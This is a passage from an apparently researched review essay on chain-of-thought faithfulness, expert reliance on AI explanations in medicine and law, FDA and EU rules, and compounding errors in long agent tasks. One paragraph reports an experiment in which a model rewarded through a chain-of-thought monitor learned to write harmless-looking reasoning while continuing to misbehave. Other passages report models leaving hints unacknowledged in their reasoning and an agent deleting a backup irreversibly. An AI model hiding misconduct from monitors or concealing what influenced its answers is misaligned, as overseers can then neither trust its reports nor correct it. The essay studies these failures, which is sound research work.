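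A sentence that states the conclusion has a particularly strong effect because it can keep the answer the same whichever other sentences are missing. Basu and Chakraborty report removing very short sentences and chains with fewer than two steps, but they do not report removing sentences that state the conclusion.

The model can also work out a missing step again, since the question is still in the prompt. In an example from Barez and colleagues, a model asked for the square root of 144 still answered 12 after the step "144 = 12 × 12" was deleted from its written reasoning. It may have used that step the first time and recalled the fact the second time.

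Basu and Chakraborty reply to the redundancy objection that if a model has *k* independent routes to its answer, removing one step can disrupt at most one of them, so necessity can be no higher than 1/*k*. They conclude that GPT-5.4, which had a necessity of 0.1% on film reviews, would need at least 1,000 routes, which is absurd. However, the inequality gives a maximum of 1,000 routes, not a minimum. Two routes would be enough to explain the low score, because deleting any step from one leaves the other intact, so necessity is zero.

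High necessity does not prove that the model used a step either. Barez and colleagues point out that a chain with a missing step may be unlike anything the model would write, so the answer may change because the text is strange rather than because the step mattered. Some developers also show only a shorter version of a model's reasoning. Testers can then edit only the visible text, and the model may do more hidden reasoning again before it answers.

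Sivakumaran, Yu and colleagues (2026) used two other tests, which have different weaknesses, in *Balancing Faithfulness and Performance in Reasoning via Multi-Listener Soft Execution*. In the first, they cut chains off at several points and forced the model to answer. If the model is already right after the first fifth of the chain, the rest probably did little to produce the answer. In the second, they planted mistakes at different points and let the model continue from there. A model that still reaches the right answer is either not relying on the faulty step or correcting it, as a good doctor would correct an error in the notes.

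### What an unfaithful chain can still show

Barez and colleagues recommend that researchers keep using chains of thought for communication and monitoring, but report a test of faithfulness whenever they present one as an explanation. Even a partial chain can be informative. The model's account of 36 + 59 left out the lookup table, but the model did also use features for addition.

Chains also seem to matter more when the evidence conflicts. Basu and Chakraborty wrote artificial film reviews and tested three models whose steps had mostly been unnecessary. Necessity was between 3% and 18% when a single word settled the verdict, and between 28% and 35% when the review mixed praise and criticism. Medical cases with conflicting test results may resemble the mixed reviews more than typical exam questions do, although nobody has shown that the result applies to such cases.

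Training can change how openly a model reports what influenced its answer. In a study that Barez and colleagues cite, DeepSeek-R1 mentioned hints 59% of the time, against 7% for DeepSeek-V3, which did not have the same reasoning training. But rewarding only correct answers can make models less open. When Sivakumaran and colleagues did this with two models on logic problems, accuracy rose by an average of 2.9 points and acknowledgement of hints fell by 1.8. Their method first rewards a model for reasoning chains that lead other models to the same answer, then separately trains it on correct answers. For Qwen3-14B, this raised acknowledgement by 2.5 points and accuracy by 1.8.

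Basing a model's reward on its chain of thought can teach it to hide misconduct. Barez and colleagues describe an experiment by Baker and colleagues in which a monitor checked the chains for signs of misconduct and its verdict affected the model's reward. The model learned to write harmless-looking chains while continuing to misbehave. A monitor is therefore most useful when developers do not train the model to satisfy it. Signs of misconduct in a chain are worth investigating, but their absence is only weak evidence that the model behaved well.

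### What this costs the person who checks the chain

Many researchers assume, without testing it, that a model's chain of thought reflects its actual computation. Barez and colleagues had GPT-4o classify 1,000 papers on chain-of-thought methods and checked the papers in high-stakes fields by hand. The central claims depended on this assumption in 14 of 35 medical papers and 3 of 13 papers in law and finance.

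If a lawyer confirms that the statute exists, that it covers the debt and that the £50 was paid towards it, the claim is in time even if the model guessed. For a single case, correct steps that did not produce the answer can therefore be good enough, provided the reader can check every step.

Written steps that did not produce the answer can mislead people who use them to predict or correct the model's behavior. A doctor who finds 20 sound explanations may trust the next diagnosis, although the model was following the suggestions in the referral letters and will also follow a wrong one. A lawyer may check every authority in a memo without learning that the model reached its conclusion because the instructions hinted at it. A chemist who finds a misread spectrum in the steps may correct it and run the agent again, but get the same wrong molecule because the misreading did not cause the answer.

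## Whether a correct answer is enough in high-stakes work

Imagine that a hospital tests two diagnostic systems, A and B, on the same 1,000 patients. Both name the wrong disease for the same 50 patients and the right one for the other 950, so each has a final-answer accuracy of 95%. When A is right, its written steps are correct, and when it is wrong, a careful doctor can usually find the bad step. B's explanations read just as well, but many contain false claims even when the diagnosis is right, and they give few clues to the error when it is wrong. If the hospital acted on every diagnosis without reading the steps, these 1,000 patients would fare the same under either system.

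Most people would still prefer A. The argument for that preference has four premises:

1. People often cannot check an answer when they have to use it, so they check the reasons.
2. That check works only if the steps are correct and the reader can verify them.
3. In law and science, the reasons are part of what the work has to deliver.
4. A system that is right for the wrong reasons is more likely to fail on new cases.

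Premises 1 and 2 only work together. Premises 3 and 4 would each favour A even if nobody reviewed its answers.

### Why people check the reasons

A doctor who reads an AI's diagnosis of rheumatoid arthritis has to start treatment before the course of the disease shows whether the diagnosis is right. The lender's lawyer has to decide whether to sue before any judge has ruled on the £50. Both can check the AI's reasons straight away, the doctor by looking up the anti-CCP result and the lawyer by asking what the payment was for. According to *Do I Trust the AI?* (2026), physicians' scepticism about language models often arises because they cannot see how a model obtained the evidence for its conclusion.

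The main objection is that people sensibly rely on many things whose workings they cannot check. Doctors prescribed aspirin for pain for nearly a century before anyone knew how it worked. *Who is afraid of black box algorithms?* (Durán and Jongsma, 2021) builds a theory of trust on this point, called computational reliabilism. Under this theory, a doctor has good grounds to believe an algorithm's result if the algorithm gives trustworthy results most of the time. Evidence for that can come from tests against known solutions and experimental data, analysis of whether results survive changes to the model, the history of successes and failures, and expert judgement.

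They also argue that explanations do not solve the problem. If a second program explains the first, the user understands the second no better than the first. This applies fairly strongly to a reasoning chain, since the same model wrote both the answer and the explanation, and the written steps may not have produced the answer. Convincing explanations have also done harm in medicine. Surgeons long preferred to treat breast cancer by removing the whole breast and surrounding tissue because, in theory, this would prevent the cancer from returning. Clinical trials eventually showed the theory was false.

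However, a track record gives only an error rate. A doctor can use it to predict that about 50 of the next 1,000 diagnoses will be wrong, but not which 50. The doctor can sometimes identify a wrong diagnosis by comparing the model's steps with the patient's record, for instance if the model has reported a negative test as positive. This check doesn't require seeing inside the model, so the objection about one opaque program explaining another does not apply.

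Durán and Jongsma do not think reliability is enough to justify acting on an algorithm's result. Suppose a reliable algorithm detects a raised risk of a dangerous infection in a premature baby. One doctor gives antibiotics at once, and another waits for symptoms because antibiotics have side effects. Both doctors believe the algorithm and put safety first, so someone still has to weigh the risk of infection against the side effects.

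A related objection is that human experts also make up their reasons afterwards. An experienced doctor may recognise a disease at a glance and construct the textbook argument later. Durán and Jongsma point out that people generally accept such explanations from each other, and that it may be unreasonable to demand more of a machine. This is a good argument against requiring every chain to be faithful, but a much weaker one against requiring the steps to be correct, because colleagues can check a doctor's explanation against the record however the doctor arrived at it, and they expect the doctor to answer for mistakes.

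### What a review is worth

Suppose the hospital now has doctors review every diagnosis. They catch and correct 60% of the errors that are visible in the chain and 20% of those that are not. These rates are invented.

| System | Wrong diagnoses | Caught | Remaining |
|---|---|---|---|
| A (chain exposes errors) | 50 | 30 | 20 |
| B (chain hides errors) | 50 | 10 | 40 |

To end up with the same 20 errors after review, B could make only 25. At these rates, 95% accuracy with A's chains leaves as many errors as 97.5% accuracy with B's. A less accurate system can therefore be the safer choice if people find its errors more easily. For example, a hospital that replaced A with a 97% accurate version of B would see 24 wrong diagnoses instead of 20.

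The calculation leaves out the 950 right diagnoses, some of which the reviewers will reject by mistake. If A's reviewers wrongly overturn 30 of them, or 3.2%, the hospital is back to the 50 errors it had without review. With B, wrongly overturning 1.1% is enough to cancel the benefit. Reviewers are also likely to make more of these mistakes with B, because its chains contain false steps even when the diagnosis is right. The distilled student in the experiment by Jiang and colleagues produced many such chains, and a reviewer who rejected every answer with a false step would discard many correct ones.

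The value of correct chains of reasoning therefore depends on how often experts who see the reasons reject wrong answers, and how often they reject right ones. Researchers can measure both rates.

### Trials with experts

Experts who see only an answer often follow it when it is wrong. The review *Augmentation or erosion?* describes an experiment by Dratsch and colleagues in which 27 radiologists rated 50 mammograms, with suggestions they believed came from a new AI product. The first ten suggestions were correct, to build trust, and 12 of the other 40 were wrong. When the suggestion was wrong, accuracy fell from 79.7% to 19.8% among inexperienced readers and from 82.3% to 45.5% among the most experienced.

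In *The effect of medical explanations from large language models on diagnostic accuracy*, Spitzer, Hendriks and colleagues (2026) tested whether a model's explanations help radiologists diagnose more accurately. They gave 101 US radiologists 20 cases, each with a short description and at least one scan. One randomly chosen group had no AI support. The others saw GPT-4's output in one of three forms: a diagnosis with little or no explanation, a ranked list of five possible diagnoses, or a diagnosis with step-by-step reasoning. Radiologists who saw the reasoning were 12.2 percentage points more accurate than those without AI, and 7.2 points more accurate than those who saw the plain diagnosis (95% confidence interval 0.3 to 14.2).

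This is the best evidence that reasoning chains help experts, but GPT-4 itself got 80% of the cases right when it wrote out its reasoning and 75% when it did not, so the radiologists in the reasoning group saw more correct suggestions. An analysis that adjusted for this still favoured the reasoning group. But in the cases where GPT-4 was equally right or wrong in every format, the radiologists' accuracy was 94.0% with reasoning and 89.6% with the plain diagnosis, and the reasoning had no significant effect.

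Spitzer and colleagues' figures for wrong diagnoses don't support their conclusion that explanations help physicians find and correct a model's errors. When both the diagnosis and the explanation were wrong, radiologists followed the diagnosis 30.4% of the time with step-by-step reasoning and 30.6% of the time with the plain output. With the ranked list, they followed the top suggestion 80.0% of the time. The comparison is rough because GPT-4 did not fail on exactly the same cases in each format. Still, if the reasoning helped, it probably did so mainly by making radiologists more likely to accept correct diagnoses.

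*Large language models improve physician accuracy but lead to false reliance* (Chanda, Wies and colleagues, 2026) examines a different kind of reason, the cited source. Its system, CORA, searches medical guidelines and textbooks and answers with links to the passages it used. Each of 46 physicians working in dermatology answered 16 questions alone, then saw CORA's answer, judged whether each cited passage supported it, and could revise their own answer. The physicians' average accuracy rose from 70.8% to 82.6%. They corrected 110 wrong answers and changed 23 right ones to wrong ones.

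The effect depended on whether the physician thought that at least one passage supported CORA's answer:

| Situation | Desired response | With apparent support | Without apparent support |
|---|---|---|---|
| Physician wrong, CORA right | Switch to CORA's answer | 93 of 121 (76.9%) | 17 of 50 (34.0%) |
| Physician right, CORA wrong | Keep own answer | 8 of 23 (34.8%) | 23 of 25 (92.0%) |

The bottom row resembles the invented rates for A and B. Physicians nearly always resisted a wrong answer when they saw that the sources did not support it, and usually gave in when the sources seemed to. Chanda and colleagues explain that a passage can be about the right disease and drug without containing the evidence needed to settle the question, and that the physicians did not reliably notice when that evidence was missing. In 23 of the 48 cases where CORA contradicted a right answer, the physician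 judged that a source supported the wrong answer.

These numbers are small, and the researchers did not vary the quality of the citations. The physicians rated the passages after seeing CORA's answer, so those already inclined to switch may have rated them generously. No group saw CORA's answers without citations. The study therefore can't establish that the citations caused anyone to abandon a right answer, though it does show that reading the sources often did not prevent it.

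In *Supporting Calibrated Reliance in AI-Assisted Decision-Making* (2026), an experiment with questions from the LSAT, the admission test for American law schools, explanations did help people catch an AI's errors. Participants who saw the AI's answer with its explanation recovered from 47.5% of its wrong answers, compared with 27.5% for those who saw only the answer. They also agreed with more of its right answers (89.2% against 62.5%) and had higher overall accuracy (72.5% against 48.5%). LSAT questions test reasoning about a short text and need no legal knowledge, so readers have what they need to check each step. This may be why explanations worked better here than in the medical trials.

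The reported rates imply that the AI answered 60% of the questions correctly, so participants who saw explanations did better than the AI alone. With a more accurate system, people could do worse than the AI alone. If system A's reviewers behaved like these participants, they would catch about 24 of its 50 errors but reject about 103 of its 950 correct answers, and the hospital would do better without the reviewers. In the dermatology study, physicians using CORA were no more accurate than CORA alone.

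Other studies mostly agree that explanations affect people's trust in an AI more than their ability to judge it. *When Reasoning looks like Hidden Understanding* (2026) reaches this conclusion about clinicians for almost every type of explanation. It also describes experiments by Xu and colleagues in which experienced primary care physicians resisted wrong advice about skin conditions better than lay people did. *AI Consilium* (2026) summarises a randomised study by Jabbour and colleagues in which biased AI advice made clinicians less accurate and visual explanations did not remove the effect.

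Part of the difficulty is that readers can miss errors in a chain of reasoning. In *Critical or Compliant?* (2025), readers who missed a flaw in a chain trusted it almost as much as readers of a flawless one, and missing steps were the hardest flaws to spot. It may help to show reviewers the underlying records as well as the reasoning. *Can LLM Judges Catch Unsafe Clinical Actions?* (2026) found that judge models detected clinical errors much better when they could see the patient data an agent had retrieved, while seeing the agent's reasoning did not improve detection overall. The same may not hold for doctors, but it would fit what happened with CORA.

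### Reasons as part of the work

The lender's lawyer has to persuade a court, so a note saying only "the claim is in time" is of little use. Later courts may also follow a judgment's reasoning in disputes with different facts, so a bad reason can do damage even if the right party won. Similarly, if a scientific paper identifies a compound correctly but misreads its spectrum, the next chemist may apply the same misreading to a different compound.

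One could object that both fields judge a conclusion only by its published justification, not by where it came from. A judge may form a view of a case early and look for supporting authorities afterwards. The chemist August Kekulé said that the ring structure of benzene came to him in a daydream, and nobody rejects it because of that. A lawyer could therefore take a bare answer from an AI and write the argument without its help.

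This objection is largely right, and it narrows the premise. The finished work needs correct reasons, but the model's chain of reasoning does not have to supply them or be faithful. In practice, though, the AI saves little time if the lawyer has to research the whole argument again, and someone who starts from a conclusion may overlook the authority against it.

The objection is strongest where a test can settle whether the answer is correct. If a model identifies the unknown liquid as ethyl acetate without giving reasons, a chemist can buy a bottle and compare the spectra. The prediction can then be valuable even if the explanation is worthless, but no such test exists for the lender's claim.

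### Right for the wrong reasons on new cases

In a well-known example of the risk, a neural network that predicted which pneumonia patients would die ranked those with asthma as less likely to die than the others. This matched the records it had learned from, because hospitals sent these patients straight to intensive care, and the extra treatment kept more of them alive. If a hospital had used the network to decide who needed intensive care, patients with asthma would have been denied the treatment they depended on.

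Someone who had seen the reason "asthma lowers the risk" could have predicted this failure. The network's test accuracy would not have revealed it, because the test patients had received the same care as the training patients.

Defenders of opaque systems reply that the network correctly estimated the risk of death under normal hospital care, which was its task. The mistake, they say, would have been to use that estimate for another purpose. They propose approving each system only for tasks on which it has been tested. They add that readable reasons can make matters worse, because people mistake a plausible association for a cause and then rely on the system for things it cannot do.

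Such testing is necessary, and reading chains of reasoning can't replace it. But testers can include only the cases they think of, and a suspicious reason in a chain can help them think of more. For example, a doctor who sees the claim about asthma would immediately ask what happens to asthma patients who receive ordinary care.

Correct steps are enough to approve a single diagnosis, but a warning like this one requires a faithful chain. A correct but unfaithful chain would have included sensible remarks about age and blood pressure without revealing the network's mistake. Premise 4 therefore supports requiring faithful chains. The premise is also a prediction about behaviour, so only tests on changed cases can confirm it for a particular model.

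### What the rules require

American law makes reviewable reasons a condition of an exemption. Some software that supports clinical decisions does not count as a medical device and so escapes regulation as one. In FDA's *Clinical Decision Support Software* (2026), issued on 29 January, the US Food and Drug Administration explains the four criteria that the software must meet:

- It does not analyse medical images or signals, such as heart traces.
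- It works with medical information, such as test results and clinical guidelines.
- It supports a health professional's judgement and does not replace or direct it.
- It enables the professional to review the basis for each recommendation independently, so that they do not rely primarily on the software.

Software that fails any of these criteria, or that advises patients directly, can still be sold, but it remains a device under the FDA's oversight. A version of GPT-4 marketed for reading scans, as in the trial by Spitzer and colleagues, would fail the criteria simply because it analyzes images.

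To enable independent review, the FDA recommends that developers describe in plain language how the software works, what data they relied on and how they validated it. The output should show how the logic applies to this patient and point out missing or unexpected data, with the most important information first to avoid overwhelming the reader. The FDA does not accept that a professional can review the basis of a critical, time-sensitive decision, because there is unlikely to be enough time. An agent advising on the breathless woman in the emergency department would probably fail for this reason. The guidance is not binding, and developers may satisfy the law in other ways.

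The FDA bases the time limit partly on automation bias, the tendency to rely too heavily on a machine's suggestions. The dermatology study suggests that this bias also affects decisions that aren't urgent. Physicians in that study had to read and rate the sources before they could change their answers, which is close to the independent review the FDA has in mind. They still abandoned correct answers when a source seemed to support a wrong one.

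The European Union's AI Act is broader. Providers of high-risk systems, which include many medical devices and tools that help courts research and apply the law, will have to make the output interpretable to the people who use it (Article 13). They must also design the system so that people can oversee it and remain aware of automation bias (Article 14). The system must achieve an appropriate level of accuracy and robustness (Article 15). Article 86 gives some people affected by an AI-supported decision the right to an explanation of the system's role and the decision's main elements. This right covers uses such as courts and public benefits but not medical devices.

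In legal practice, the duty falls on the professional. Under Rule 11 of the Federal Rules of Civil Procedure, a lawyer who signs a filing in a US federal court certifies that, after reasonable inquiry, its legal arguments are supported by existing law or by a serious case for changing it. A lawyer who files citations that an AI invented is still responsible for them. Rule 52 requires a federal judge who decides a case without a jury to set out the findings of fact and conclusions of law. A judge who got the right outcome from an AI would still have to write both, and an appeal court could send the case back if they were inadequate.

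## How errors accumulate over many steps

A longer argument gives an AI more chances to make a mistake, and it gives a lawyer who has to answer for every step more to check. Agents now write chains of reasoning with dozens or hundreds of steps, and a well-known calculation suggests that chains this long should usually fail. The arithmetic is correct, but its assumptions only partly hold.

### The compounding model

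Suppose a model gets each step right with probability *p*, whatever happened in the steps before. It gets the first step right with probability *p*, the first two with probability *p* × *p*, and all *n* steps with probability

P(all *n* steps correct) = *p*ⁿ

An accuracy of 99% per step sounds high, but over 100 steps it gives a fully correct chain only 37% of the time.

| Accuracy per step | 10 steps | 100 steps | 1,000 steps | Longest chain that succeeds at least half the time |
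|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.95 | 60% | 0.6% | under 0.1% | 13 steps |
| 0.99 | 90% | 37% | under 0.1% | 68 steps |
| 0.998 | 98% | 82% | 14% | 346 steps |
| 0.999 | 99% | 90% | 37% | 692 steps |

Repairing errors has the same effect as avoiding them. If a model with a per-step accuracy of 0.99 repairs 80% of its errors, only 0.2% of its steps stay wrong, as if its accuracy were 0.998. Its success rate over 100 steps then rises from 37% to 82%.

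If each step is correct with probability *p*, the success rate falls to *s* after ln *s* / ln *p* steps. *The Illusion of Diminishing Returns* (Sinha, Arun and colleagues, 2025) uses this formula to argue that, once accuracy is high, a gain that looks negligible on a short test makes much longer chains possible. For example, raising per-step accuracy from 99% to 99.9% makes the achievable chain about ten times as long.

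The pessimistic view of error accumulation comes from a 2023 talk by Yann LeCun, a pioneer of deep learning. He defines *e* as the chance that a token takes the answer outside the set of correct answers. A slide quoted by PPC Land, an online trade publication, gives the probability that an answer of *n* tokens is correct as (1 − *e*)ⁿ, "assuming independence of errors". According to Sawtell-Rickson's *Autoregressive Errors are Independent?* (2025), LeCun has since called independence a strong assumption. Miranda's *Autoregressive Models + LLMs Exponential Error-Compounding Argument* (2026) accepts the algebra but treats whether the errors of real systems are independent and impossible to recover from as an empirical question.

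*Is there a half-life for the success rates of AI agents?* (Ord, 2025) measures a task's length in the minutes a person would need for it, rather than in steps. It proposes that an agent has a constant chance of failing in each of those minutes. Every agent would then have a half-life, the task length at which it succeeds half the time, and doubling the length of a task would square the probability of success. One possible reason for the constant chance of failure is that a long task consists of many subtasks, and failing any of them fails the whole task.

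The conclusion that long chains of reasoning must fail rests on four assumptions: errors are independent, accuracy is the same at every step, errors are never corrected, and the result depends on every step.

### Wrong steps that do no damage

Exam results contradict the assumption that an answer is right only if every step is right. In the distillation experiment by Jiang and colleagues, the student model's chains had 8.8 steps on average before training, and the judge model marked 30.6% of the steps as wrong. If one wrong step always made the answer wrong, only about 4% of the answers would have been right, but the student got 72.9% right. Guessing among four options would give 25%, which explains some of the difference. The wrong steps may also have concerned side issues, later steps may have corrected them, or the written steps may not have produced the answer.

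The compounding model assumes that one wrong step makes the whole chain wrong, which is true by definition if the goal is a correct chain. A legal memo with one false step out of 100 contains an error even if the client wins. The model is therefore better at predicting how often a long chain is free of errors than how often its answer is right. It also fits agents that take actions better than models that only write, because some actions are final. *The Long-Horizon Task Mirage?* (Wang, Bai and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of an agent moving a database that deletes the backup before it has finished transferring the data, which no later step can undo.

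### Uneven difficulty

An average step accuracy of 0.99 can hide large differences between cases. Suppose that half of a hospital's cases are easy, with a step accuracy of 1.0, and half are hard, with 0.98, so the average is 0.99. Over 100 steps, all of the easy cases succeed and 13% of the hard ones do. The overall success rate is therefore 57%, compared with 37% if every case had a step accuracy of 0.99.

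Such a mixture of easy and hard cases can also make an agent appear to improve during a task. At the first step, 1% of the chains go wrong. By step 100, most of the hard cases have failed, so the chains that are still correct are mainly easy ones, and only about 0.2% of them go wrong at the next step. The pooled error rate has fallen, although no case has become easier.

Differences between the steps of a single chain have the opposite effect. If 98 steps are certain to succeed and two have a 50% chance each, the average accuracy is again 0.99, but the chain succeeds only 25% of the time.

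*LEAD* (Pushkin and Abbé, 2026) tests models on Checkers Jumping, a puzzle in which two blocks of *n* pieces on a single row have to swap places in (*n* + 1)² − 1 moves. The prompt gave the winning strategy, so the models only had to carry it out. In one set-up, every move was a separate request that showed the model only the current position. This prevents old text from confusing the model, but also stops it from noticing and undoing an earlier mistake. Most moves had an error rate near zero, while a few went wrong more than half the time.

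Asking the model for each move several times and taking a vote helps only if the model is usually right about that move. With five votes, an accuracy of 90% on a move rises to 99%, but 40% falls to 32%. Voting therefore gave erratic results. GPT-5.2 solved the puzzle in every run at *n* = 14, in none at *n* = 15 and in 96% at *n* = 16. The puzzle needs 255 moves at *n* = 15 and 288 at *n* = 16, so the total number of moves cannot explain the failure. Different models also struggled with different moves, which suggests that the difficulty depends partly on the model.

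Pushkin and Abbé's method, LEAD, asks the model several times for the next move and accepts it if all the answers agree. If they disagree, the model writes out the next eight moves, starting both from the current position and from the one before. The program discards any continuation that conflicts with a move already made and takes a vote among the rest. Looking ahead can help because a bad move may lead to a visible contradiction a few moves later. With LEAD, GPT-5.2 solved every run from *n* = 13 to *n* = 16 and 80% at *n* = 17, where voting alone had solved none. The smaller o4-mini went from 0% to 76% at *n* = 13. However, a puzzle has exact rules and a fully visible position, whereas a wrong assumption about a patient may not produce a contradiction within eight steps, or at all.

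### Errors that lead to more errors

Sinha and colleagues tested the assumptions of constant accuracy and independence with a task that is easy at every step. The prompt lists five-letter words, each with a whole number between −99 and 99. In each turn, the model receives a word, looks up its number and adds it to a running total, so it needs no plan or outside knowledge. The researchers used Qwen3 and Gemma3 models with 4 to 32 billion parameters and told them to answer without reasoning first. All except the smallest model in each family got the first turn right almost every time. But within 15 turns, even the best model, Qwen3-32B, had made at least one mistake in more than half of its runs. A model with a constant accuracy of 99% per turn would have taken 69 turns to reach that point.

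Accuracy on individual turns fell as the conversation went on. To find out why, Sinha and colleagues replaced the model's earlier answers with artificial ones that contained a chosen share of errors, and measured accuracy at turn 100. Accuracy was lower than at the start even after an error-free history, so length alone reduces accuracy somewhat. It fell further as the share of errors rose. They call this effect of earlier errors self-conditioning, and suggest that a model trained to predict the most likely continuation of a text will tend to continue a record full of mistakes with more mistakes.

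Larger models did not solve this problem. Kimi-K2, DeepSeek-V3 and Qwen3-235B, which all have more than 200 billion parameters, were almost perfect at turn 100 after an error-free history, but their accuracy still dropped when the history contained errors.

Self-conditioning means that errors are not independent, because one error makes later ones more likely. It does not make an error-free chain less likely, since it begins only after the first error. But a chain with one mistake soon has several, so anyone trying to correct it has more to repair.

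Models that reason before each answer did not show self-conditioning. With thinking switched on, Qwen3 models kept the same accuracy at turn 100 even when every earlier answer was wrong. One possible reason is that their training rewarded success at the task instead of likely continuations. Another is that the software removes the reasoning from earlier turns, so the model approaches each turn afresh. The second explanation has some support, because deleting the earlier turns also reduced self-conditioning in models without thinking. Telling those models to check their answers did not completely remove the effect.

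This result does not show that thinking models repair errors, because the test scores each update separately. Adding the right number to a wrong total counts as correct even though the new total is still wrong, just as a drug dose calculated correctly from the wrong body weight is still wrong.

Reasoning also increased how much a model could do in one turn. Without it, DeepSeek-V3 and other large models could not reliably add more than six numbers at once. GPT-5 with reasoning added 2,176 with at least 80% accuracy, which would require about 99.99% accuracy per step under the compounding model. The next best, Claude 4 Sonnet, managed 432. These results are for 2025 models on an artificial task that a model can split into independent parts, unlike most agent work. But Sinha and colleagues also report self-conditioning on three agent benchmarks that are more realistic.

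A planted mistake can also survive without causing new ones. In *Context Injection and Long-Horizon Reliability*, Serval (2026) had Qwen3-8B, with thinking off, keep a ledger for up to 400 steps and number each record. The model made no counting errors in 8,000 steps. When Serval raised one number in the model's history by 10, the model kept counting from the wrong number in all 20 runs. Repeating the true count before each message corrected the model's count within two steps. Similarly, an agent whose notes contain a misread blood test could keep using the wrong result until something makes it check the original. This evidence is limited, since it comes from one small model on a bookkeeping task.

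In the same ledger, the model's error rate in recognising records it had already seen rose from about 0.2% per step in the first half to 1.1% in the second, while its counting stayed perfect throughout. A single figure for accuracy per step would not show this difference.

Wang and colleagues studied which kinds of failure become more common in longer tasks. They built a benchmark called HORIZON and collected more than 3,100 trajectories from GPT-5 variants and Claude models working with websites, operating systems, databases and simulated robots. They define a task's length as the smallest number of useful actions that would complete it, so retrying the same action 50 times does not make a task longer. They lengthened tasks by inserting necessary steps or combining several tasks.

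As tasks grew longer, planning errors and memory failures, such as forgetting a restriction from the original instructions, made up a larger share of failures. The length at which agents began to fail depended on the setting. An agent controlling a simulated robot could fail when a task required three consecutive steps, while web agents coped with similar numbers. Accuracy on short tasks is a poor guide to accuracy on long ones because some errors rarely occur in short tasks. A judge model classified the failures, and the researchers compared its classifications with those of human experts on only 40 trajectories. The model agreed closely with the experts (a kappa of 0.84), but the experts agreed less well with each other (0.61), so the boundaries between categories are uncertain.

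### The first invalid step in medical image questions

Jung, Jeong and colleagues (2026), in *Breaking Failure Cascades*, looked for accumulating errors in medicine. They gave four models questions about medical images, without answer options, from three benchmarks and split the models' reasoning into sentences. For each chain of reasoning, they calculated the first failure point, *k*/*K*, where *k* is the position of the first invalid step and *K* is the number of steps. They also calculated the failure accumulation rate, the share of the remaining steps that were invalid.

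Reasoning chains that failed earlier were more likely to end in a wrong answer. Chains with wrong answers also had more invalid steps after the first failure, especially if that failure came early. Jung and colleagues conclude that early errors cause further errors, which lead to the wrong answer.

The method of judging steps weakens this conclusion. GPT-5-mini counted a step as valid if it agreed with an expert's reasoning or helped to derive the correct answer, so it could mark a step invalid even if the step followed reasonably from an earlier mistake. For example, in the case of the woman with swollen knuckles, the chain first went wrong at step 3 of 5, which gives a first failure point of 0.6. The accumulation rate is 100% if the judge counts the last two steps as invalid and 0% if it counts them as valid. Part of the link between invalid steps and wrong answers therefore comes from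 the definition of a valid step. Difficult images could also cause both early mistakes and wrong answers, without the mistakes causing the wrong answers.

Training provides a more direct test. Jung and colleagues trained models with penalties for invalid steps in chains that ended in a wrong answer, and made the penalty for the first step up to 2.7 times as large as for the last. Early failures fell from 58.6% to 13.4%. On five benchmarks from outside the training data, the overall accuracy of Qwen3-VL-8B-Thinking rose from 26.73% to 30.74%. The comparison is rough, but if early failures caused most of the wrong answers, removing so many should have raised accuracy by more than four points. The judge used the same criteria for the training rewards and the failure analysis, so the models may partly have learned to write steps that meet those criteria. The study supports correcting the first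 error early, but it does not show how many wrong answers that would prevent.

### Consistency over repeated runs

Success rates over many tasks do not show whether an agent fails on the same tasks every time. Two agents could each diagnose 80% of cases correctly, but one might always solve the same 80 out of 100 cases and fail on the other 20, while the other solves each case on four out of five attempts. A hospital could learn which cases to keep away from the first agent, but any diagnosis from the second might be wrong.

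Researchers measure this difference with pass@*k*, the chance that at least one of *k* runs succeeds, and pass^*k*, the chance that all of them do. Over five runs, the agent that has an 80% chance of solving each case on any run has a pass@5 of 99.97% but a pass^5 of only 33%. For the agent that always solves the same 80% of cases, both are 80%. Pass@*k* is the relevant measure when a test can identify the successful run, as when a chemist compares proposed structures with a spectrum. But a medical agent usually runs only once for each patient, and a scientific agent that reaches a different conclusion on each run gives no firm basis for a finding.

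*Towards a Science of AI Agent Reliability* (Rabanser, Kapoor and colleagues, 2026) defines outcome consistency as the average of (2*p̂* − 1)² over all tasks, where *p̂* is the share of runs that succeed on a task. With five runs per task, a task scores 1 if all five succeed, 0.36 if four do and 0.04 if three do. A task also scores 1 if all five runs fail, so the measure is useful only alongside accuracy, because an agent that never solves anything gets a perfect score.

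The researchers tested 15 models released between early 2024 and mid-2026, the newest including GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus 4.7, and ran each model five times on every task. One benchmark, GAIA, has 165 tasks that require web searches, files and several steps of reasoning. The other, τ-bench, simulates customer service. The researchers used only 26 of its 50 airline tasks because earlier work had found errors in the rest. Where possible, they set the models to always choose the most likely token, which removes most of the deliberate randomness. Reasoning models do not offer this setting.

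Outcome consistency was low for all models, and agents often failed on tasks they had solved in another run. They tended to choose similar kinds of action in each run but in a different order. Smaller models were often at least as consistent as larger ones, perhaps because larger models have more ways to approach a task. Reasoning models were generally more reliable than the others, but their reliability improved less than their accuracy.

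Consistency is one of four dimensions in the study, along with robustness to changed conditions, predictability and safety. The overall reliability score averages the first three. Rabanser and colleagues keep safety separate because an average could hide a rare catastrophic failure. Over 24 months of releases, overall reliability improved moderately on τ-bench and hardly at all on GAIA. Newer models' average confidence better matched how often they succeeded. On GAIA, however, their confidence did not separate successes from failures any better than older models' did, so a user could not rely on it to decide which answers to check.

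The tests used one scaffold per benchmark and included no medical or legal tasks. The results are good evidence that higher accuracy does not guarantee consistency, but they do not measure how consistent agents are in diagnosis or legal research.

### What higher reliability costs in task length

METR, a research organisation that tests AI agents, measures how long a task can be before an agent becomes unreliable. Task length here means the time a human expert would need. METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* defines a model's 50% time horizon as the task length at which the model is predicted to succeed half the time. The 80% horizon is the length at which it is predicted to succeed 80% of the time. To estimate these horizons, METR runs each model about eight times on each task and fits a curve that predicts success from task length, as Epoch AI's *METR Time Horizons*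 explains.

Under a constant failure rate, the 80% horizon would be about a third of the 50% horizon, because 0.8³ is roughly 0.5. *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Software Tasks* (2025), METR's original paper, found a larger gap, with 80% horizons four to six times shorter than 50% horizons. Claude 3.7 Sonnet, for example, had a 50% horizon of 59 minutes and an 80% horizon of 15. Both horizons doubled about every seven months, so at that rate the 80% horizon would reach the current 50% horizon in a little over a year. The paper had too few tasks to measure horizons with confidence at success rates such as 95%.

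Horizons have grown considerably since then. In January, METR (2026) re-estimated the horizons of 14 models with a new set of tasks and put the 50% horizon of Claude Opus 4.5 at 320 minutes. A correction in March lowered the values for recent models by up to 20%. In May, METR added an early version of Claude Mythos Preview, with a horizon of at least 16 hours, and warned that its current tasks cannot reliably measure horizons longer than that.

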